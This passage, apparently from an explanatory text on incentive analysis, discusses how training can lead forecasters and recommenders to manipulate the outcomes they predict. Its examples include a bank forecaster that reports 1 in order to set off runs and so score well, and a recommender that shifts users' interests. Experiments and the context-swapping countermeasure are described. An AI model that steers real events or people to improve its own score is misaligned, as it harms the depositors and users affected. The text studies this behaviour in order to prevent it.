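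One explanation is that selection between learners favours reward over a longer period than the learners themselves optimise for. When the experimenters replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, and so tends to get a higher reward.

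The same effect appeared in Q-learning without any outer algorithm. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. This result required an artificial start, in which the learner remembered one bad experience of repeated defection and began as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

The slow depositors create the same opportunity. Suppose a forecaster tracks the average loss for each possible report and repeats each report for many weeks before trying another. Last week's report then nearly always equals this week's, so the average loss is about 0.05 for a report of 1 and about 0.16 for a report of 0.8. The forecaster learns to report 1, even though no single report can affect the outcome used to score it.

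#### Moving the learners around

To counter this, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner makes the next step easier in one copy, another learner gets the benefit because the first has moved to a different copy.

For the slow depositors, imagine forecasters that each cover one region and change regions every week. One always reports 1 and the others always report 0.8.

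| | Loss of the forecaster that reports 1 | Loss of the next forecaster in its region |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 0.05 | 0.05 (the same forecaster) |
| Rotation | 0.20 | 0.07 |

With rotation, the forecaster that reports 1 always arrives in a region where the last report was 0.8. The bank there survives with probability 0.2, and the forecaster loses a full point when it does, so its average loss is 0.2. Its own report makes the bank very likely to fail, but only after the next forecaster has taken over. The other forecasters lose 0.16 on average, so selection now works against the one that sets off runs. The method assumes that the regions do not affect one another, which would be false in a national panic.

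In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except with a population of 10 and intervals of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also eliminated the failures of Q-learning.

A third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. In 20 trials, population-based training with 20 learners improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weak predictors could not exploit the incentive. Context swapping made no significant difference to the changes. Krueger and colleagues believe it does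 not suit this setting, because the copies of the environment become increasingly different and a recommender may need to behave differently in each.

In the recommender experiment, the simulation made users respond to every recommendation, so they were certain to change somewhat. The evidence that the recommender learned to influence them is therefore the difference between the results of the two training methods.

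#### Later evidence

The later simulations by Hudson and by Farquhar and colleagues also showed that training can produce learners that exploit such incentives. All these experiments used simple learners in invented environments, and none tested whether a large language model would learn to influence real events if it were trained on events that its own forecasts had influenced.

A direct test could train two copies of a model on the same kinds of question, with readers seeing only the first copy's forecasts before the outcomes occur. The experimenters would then compare what the two copies publish for the same audience. A difference alone would not show that the first copy is steering outcomes, because it will also learn how readers react in order to forecast accurately. The experimenters would also have to check whether the first copy departs from the self-consistent report in the direction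 that makes outcomes more predictable.

### What the network has learned to pursue

A network can score well without having the score as its goal. Suppose that the developers train three networks only on old records of the original bank, from weeks when nobody read a forecast. One network has learned to estimate the risk without publication. Another has learned to publish a number that will be accurate once people have read it. The third has learned to publish whatever number will get the best Brier score. On the old records, all three report 0.2. After release, if they know how depositors react, their reports differ:

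| What the network pursues | Nobody reads the report | Depositors react as usual | A guarantee halves the chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without publication | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy after publication | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Best score after publication | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 |

The diagram of the training run has no path through later failures, so it admits no instrumental control incentive on them. This is correct for the training score, but it doesn't protect depositors from the third network. A new diagram of that network's published report, with the goal it actually learned as the utility, does have a path through the failure. The path criterion cannot limit how often training produces such a network, so the safety bound for consequence-invariant predictors is meant to do that.

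Conversely, a network may have an opportunity to gain from a bank run and never use it, because it has no model of its own influence. Carey noted in 2024 that most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models. A forecaster that has learned only which balance sheets precede failures may not account for the effects of its own report.

More capable forecasters are less likely to remain ignorant in this way. Carey discusses a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it achieves its goals robustly across different changes to that environment. A forecaster that stayed accurate through guarantees, rumours and changes in its readership would therefore have to know something about how readers react, and the same knowledge would help it manipulate them. Carey cautions that real systems do not cope with every possible change,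 so they may have only part of a causal model, and that whatever they know may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily find or alter it.

Designers could still test the behaviour of a language model that makes forecasts. Kenton and colleagues observe that you can simply tell a human how the consequences of an action have changed. You can also tell a language model, so unlike the typical learned policy, it may adapt even though its parameters are fixed. Each answer may then be a decision in its own right. The designers could describe the three situations in the table to the model and ask what it would publish in each. A change in its report would not by itself be a bad sign, since the network that aims for accuracy also changes its report. The worrying pattern is a report of 1 when depositors react as usual and 0.05 under the guarantee. The test would be informative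 only if the model believed the descriptions and answered as it would in real use.

### Why analyse incentives before training

Everitt and colleagues argue that incentive analysis is useful because incentives capture some of the main forces on a system's behaviour and can be studied without fully understanding its internal workings. The other forces they list include computational limits, the learning algorithm and the system's interface with its environment. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues confirm that the learning algorithm matters, but they also give a reason not to rely on it. A change that looks harmless, such as adding a round of selection between networks, can reveal a hidden incentive. If no path runs through the outcome at any level, there is no incentive for such a change to reveal.

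Designers can therefore compare training arrangements before they build anything. For example, they might be deciding whether to train the bank forecaster on old records or keep training it on the outcomes of its published reports. With gradient descent, the second arrangement leads to a report of 0.8, which may look acceptable in trials because it is accurate after publication. The diagram shows that this arrangement would become dangerous if somebody later chose between versions by their published scores. Training on old records avoids this, provided the developers also use old records to choose between versions.

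According to Carey, the analysis is most useful to designers who know what affects what but not how strongly. Designers with abundant experimental data may be able to measure the behaviour directly, without graphical criteria. Those who know too little about the causal structure cannot apply the criteria. Carey acknowledges that few projects have turned the theory into practical specifications, and that it is not yet known how well these will work.

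Removing the path has a limited but definite benefit for the three networks in the table. All three score the same on old records, so the score gives developers no reason to prefer the one that would set off runs.
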